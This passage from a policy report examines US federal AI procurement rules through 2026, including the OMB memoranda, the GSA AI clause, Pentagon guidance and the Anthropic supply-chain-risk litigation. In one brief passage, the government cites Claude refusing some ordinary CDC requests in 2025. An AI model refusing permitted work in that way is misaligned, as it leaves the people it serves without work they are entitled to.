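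Anna Ida Hudig, Emma Marlene Kallina and Jatinder Singh found much the same in the UK and the EU when they interviewed buyers, suppliers and procurement experts for a paper at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. OwnYourAI's summary, *It's Just a Wild, Wild West*, lists 16 interviewees. The interviewees described AI that came with software updates or inside products such as vehicles and traffic lights, and pilot projects that stayed below the spending level that requires a full procurement and then continued indefinitely. The researchers recommend several things that Rubenstein also wanted, including mixed teams, impact assessments and flexible contracts. According to the CHI 2026 map, a site that reviews the conference's papers, they caution that their findings are "not statistically generalisable".

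A risk assessment that begins with acquisition planning would miss AI added in a software update. Three of the seven US cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, which could cover free tools as well as purchases. Rubenstein's inventory would record such tools once they were in use, but his plan would need a similar review to check them beforehand.

When the cities did question vendors, many refused to answer. Some cited intellectual property to withhold even basic facts, such as how accurate a system was for different demographic groups. One IT director could reject products because her city's policy required AI review, and she did so when a vendor told her that information about its model's performance was "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers couldn't block purchases, and many went ahead although the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. This is good evidence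 for making disclosure a condition of award, because a reviewer who can only advise is easy to overrule.

Few contracts make up for what buyers fail to learn beforehand. In ongoing research, Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. They found that 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, including audit rights, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. That 2.4% is about 90 provisions, fewer than one for every two contracts, so many of the contracts evidently have no fairness clause. The high share of boilerplate proves little, since one strong audit clause could be enough.

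Giulia Cusenza reaches a similar conclusion in her abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), based on a systematic analysis of publicly available state contracts. She compared their terms on data, intellectual property, testing, security and the involvement of affected people, and found a persistent gap between what policymakers hope for and what the contracts require. She attributes the gap to weak bargaining power, generic templates and vendors knowing more than buyers, and calls public procurement "a blunt regulatory instrument". Her proposed remedies include legislation, joint purchasing and standard AI contracts.

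These findings apply only partly to federal agencies. AI probably arrives in software updates there too, because federal agencies use much of the same commercial software. They are probably also short of expertise. The GovLab's *A Snapshot of AI Procurement Challenges* (2023), which was based on interviews with unnamed public officials and funded by Google Cloud, lists relationships with vendors and unfamiliarity with the technology among five kinds of difficulty. Johnson and colleagues cite it as evidence about the federal government.

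Federal agencies have more bargaining power than cities. They awarded more than $2 billion in contracts for services that rely on AI in fiscal year 2022, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), and no city buys on that scale. A vendor that turns down one city can sell to another, but it could not avoid an audit condition by switching agencies if federal law imposed the same condition on all of them. The refusals in these studies are therefore weak evidence that vendors would refuse Rubenstein's terms.

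### The rules for commercial products

Federal agencies face their own obstacle in Part 12 of the FAR, which covers commercial products. In their June 2026 Yale Journal on Regulation post, *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem call Part 12 structurally unfit and explain how it works. The rules date from a 1994 law meant to make the government buy more like a business. Agencies must research the market and buy a commercial product if a suitable one exists, and they have little power to impose terms that are not customary in that market. An agency may ask for information about a model's training, or for its audit logs, but the vendor can refuse.

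Goodwin and Salem are most concerned about agencies that use AI to write regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to base rules on relevant factors, and they conclude that an agency generally cannot buy a model under Part 12, use it in rulemaking and still comply. They propose buying AI for such work under Part 15, which lets agencies negotiate their own terms on training and audits, though they accept that this would be slower.

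Their conclusion seems too strong, because some vendors may agree to disclose what an agency asks for. But disclosure might not be enough. A language model's training data includes a vast amount of text from the internet, and a list of it would not show why the model recommended repealing a particular rule. Testing the model's answers might tell the agency more. Part 15 lets an agency negotiate, but it does not require the vendor to agree.

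The post does expose a weakness in any version of Rubenstein's plan that relies on contracting officers' discretion. If few AI vendors accept outside audits from their private customers, an officer buying under Part 12 may struggle to insist on them. A statute could overcome this. The Huawei ban, for example, applies to commercial products too. Without such a statute, agencies that want special terms for AI will be working against White House policy. In its memo *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services*, OMB invites agencies to consult it when they are considering a non-commercial purchase.

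## Federal rules for buying AI from 2021 to December 2026

Rubenstein wanted Congress to write his main proposals into law, but most of the rules since 2021 have come from the White House and the agencies. The main exception is the inventory of AI uses, which the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 required agencies to publish for five years. In the same act, Congress told OMB to make sure AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data, but mostly left OMB to decide how.

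### The White House memoranda

OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued under President Biden in March 2024, covered agencies' use of AI, whether they bought it or built it. If a use could affect people's rights or safety, the agency had to assess its likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. From December 2024, agencies had to stop using systems that didn't meet the requirements, unless they had a waiver or an extension. For a tool that screened benefit claims, the agency also had to check for and reduce discrimination.

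These checks applied to the use of a system, so an agency could sign a contract first and assess the system later. Rubenstein wanted the assessment done before the purchase, when the agency could still easily decide not to buy. But a rule about use also covers AI that an agency gets for free or through a software update.

A second memorandum, M-24-18 of September 2024, covered purchasing and came closer to Rubenstein's plan. It directed purchasing staff to work with technical, legal and privacy staff, obtain enough information from vendors to evaluate their systems, and negotiate rights in data. Most of this applied only to solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025. OMB, by then under President Trump, replaced both memoranda eleven days later, on April 3, too soon to tell whether the purchasing rules would have worked.

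The replacements, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing, kept much of the Biden policy. Under M-25-21, agencies must still publish yearly inventories. They must also meet requirements for "high-impact" AI, which serves as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test this AI and assess its impact before using it, monitor it afterwards, and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. OMB dropped the separate duty to find and reduce discrimination.

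Under M-25-22, agencies should assemble a mixed team when planning a purchase and determine early whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. Vendors may not train commercial models on the government's nonpublic data without its consent. Agencies should also guard against dependence on one vendor and favor American AI. A benefits agency buying a fraud detector would therefore have to consider the risks while planning, but could leave the full assessment until after signing the contract.

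### The unbiased AI principles

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sets two conditions for federal purchases, both quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

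The order overlaps with Rubenstein's argument, although its politics are different. He worried that agencies buy a vendor's policy choices along with its software, and the order bars developers from "intentionally encod[ing] partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers. It exempts judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. This exemption is a modest transparency rule, and Mulligan and Bamberger also wanted a system's value choices to be visible. But the order labels one set of values as dogma, so it is hardly neutral itself, and a vendor cannot easily prove that a model has no ideology.

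In memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, OMB explained how to apply the principles. Agencies must ask LLM vendors for basic documents, including the policy on acceptable use and a summary of the model's training, capabilities and limits. They can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, when they need it. Under the executive order, OMB had to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

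### The General Services Administration's contract clause

OMB's memoranda apply to agencies, while vendors are bound only by their contracts, so the GSA drafted a standard contract clause for AI. It published the first version on March 6, 2026. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), the clause was meant to carry out M-25-22. The GSA had planned to add it to its main catalogue contracts in their next update, but after industry complained, it postponed the change and extended the comment period to April 3.

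The draft covered both AI that a contractor supplied to the government and AI that the contractor used in doing the work, according to JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). A consulting firm that used a chatbot to help write a report might have had to comply. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes "material new requirements" on data rights, disclosure, security and performance.

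A revised version followed in June as a proposed rule and drew more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that much of the argument was about who should be responsible for a model. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, said it could not take responsibility for models it did not control. The chipmaker Nvidia objected to passing duties down to the publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These publishers may have no contract with the government and may never see its data.

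Both companies had a point. A bidder can answer Rubenstein's questions only if it knows how the system was made, but in 2026 a bidder is often reselling someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, wrote that resellers generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or make its developer disclose the intermediate steps behind an answer. However, if resellers were exempt altogether, an agency could avoid the rules by buying through one.

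Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the clause was "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices" in the commercial AI market. Part 12 of the FAR already presents this obstacle. If customary terms set the limit, the government cannot use its contracts to improve on what the market offers. Other companies warned that they might sell to the government outside the GSA's contracts.

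The GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to include it in new contracts from October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause remains policy until the GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking.

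The GSA gave industry much of what it had asked for. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and a contractor's own use of AI is generally exempt if the government neither receives nor accesses the tool, though the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. Duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but must now use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

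Most of the data terms limit who can see government information. Companies that provide hosting, support or security may access it only as far as their work requires. The clause also defines "government usage context" as information that comes from the government's use of an AI system and that could reveal how the government works. For example, a thousand chatbot questions from the same office could show what it is planning, even though a single question may reveal nothing.

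The disclosure terms are the closest to Rubenstein's plan. A contractor must tell the government within seven days if a change to a system materially increases bias in its output, weakens its safety guardrails or makes it less accurate. Rubenstein wanted bidders to explain how they would stop a system from drifting from its purpose, and this clause deals with the same problem after the award. It relies on the contractor to notice and disclose the change, but the government can also check by running automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety.

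The GSA weakened the neutrality requirements in the final clause. It dropped the ban on building in partisan judgments and instead asks contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. It also removed nearly every mention of "unbiased AI principles". But as Will (2026) points out in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Jessica Tillipman, who had criticized the military's AI contracts, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually".

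Under the final clause, the government may suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unsolved performance problems. If the government ends a contract because the vendor is at fault, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order. Will's account of the final clause does not cover permitted use, the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

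### The Pentagon's guidance

The Pentagon based new guidance on the unbiased AI principles three weeks after the GSA cut most of its references to them. In a memo dated October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told purchasing officials that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory.

Harper describes three templates that came with the memo. The office that needs the AI uses the first to choose what the vendor must disclose. The second provides solicitation language listing the documents that vendors must provide, and the third provides contract language. Officials can adapt all three to the risk of each purchase. The guidance also notes that resellers will know less about a model than its developer does.

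This procedure is much like the one Rubenstein recommended, but the standard is different. The Pentagon wrote these templates to check whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, so a vendor could satisfy them without saying whether a targeting tool makes more mistakes in bad weather.

### Rubenstein's proposals and the rules in force

The table compares six of Rubenstein's proposals with the federal rules as they stood in early December 2026.

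| Proposal | Status | Rule now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Public inventory | Adopted | Yearly agency inventories, with exceptions for defense and intelligence |
| AI risk assessment before purchase | Partly adopted | Impact assessment for high-impact AI, due before use and open to waiver |
| Questions to bidders | Partly adopted | Documents required from LLM vendors, mainly about truthfulness and neutrality |
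| Ethical AI as an award criterion | Partly adopted | LLMs must follow the unbiased AI principles; no general duty to score fairness or explainability |
| Outside audit | Absent | Government may run its own tests under the GSA clause; no general duty to admit independent auditors |
| Trade-secret waiver | Absent | Some documents on request; agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable |

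The government has mostly adopted the parts of "Acquiring Ethical AI" that require paperwork from agencies and vendors. It has not adopted the two that would let outsiders examine a vendor's system, and vendors had the most reason to resist those two.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic had a good working relationship before their dispute over the limits on Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without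 a person's control.

That fall, while discussing a new platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

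Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, saw these threats as contradictory because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

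Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

In a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, that it wanted limits stricter than the law, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also accused it of seeking an "approval role" in operations. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, a commander would understandably object. The government also cited Claude's refusal in 2025 of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial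 version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Lin found little to support the fear of sabotage. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It also could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, so its two limits existed only as written terms. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In court the government relied instead on an argument about trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government which did not trust Claude could simply stop buying it.

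The designation rested on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. On August 27, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and misused the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". That statute did not allow Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon, objected in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

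On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on the second statute and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the free speech and due process claims.

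Much of the disagreement was about the word "manipulate". The second statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read the word to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, so it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading treats open contract terms as if they were sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion carried out by deception.

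The courts differ partly because the two statutes are worded differently, but the wording does not explain their disagreement over free speech. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, a vendor that openly insists on a limit may risk exclusion as well as losing a contract. That would discourage vendors from offering the military the kind of safeguards Rubenstein hoped they would compete on.

The dispute is also evidence of how much federal buying power can influence AI companies. Anthropic told Lin's court that its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars if the government's measures took effect. That loss would be far larger than most purchasing rules could cause, but Anthropic still did not remove the limits. A company that cared less about them might have removed them, and Hegseth said other vendors had never objected.

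Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit issued its decision, so the government had lost under one statute and won under the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
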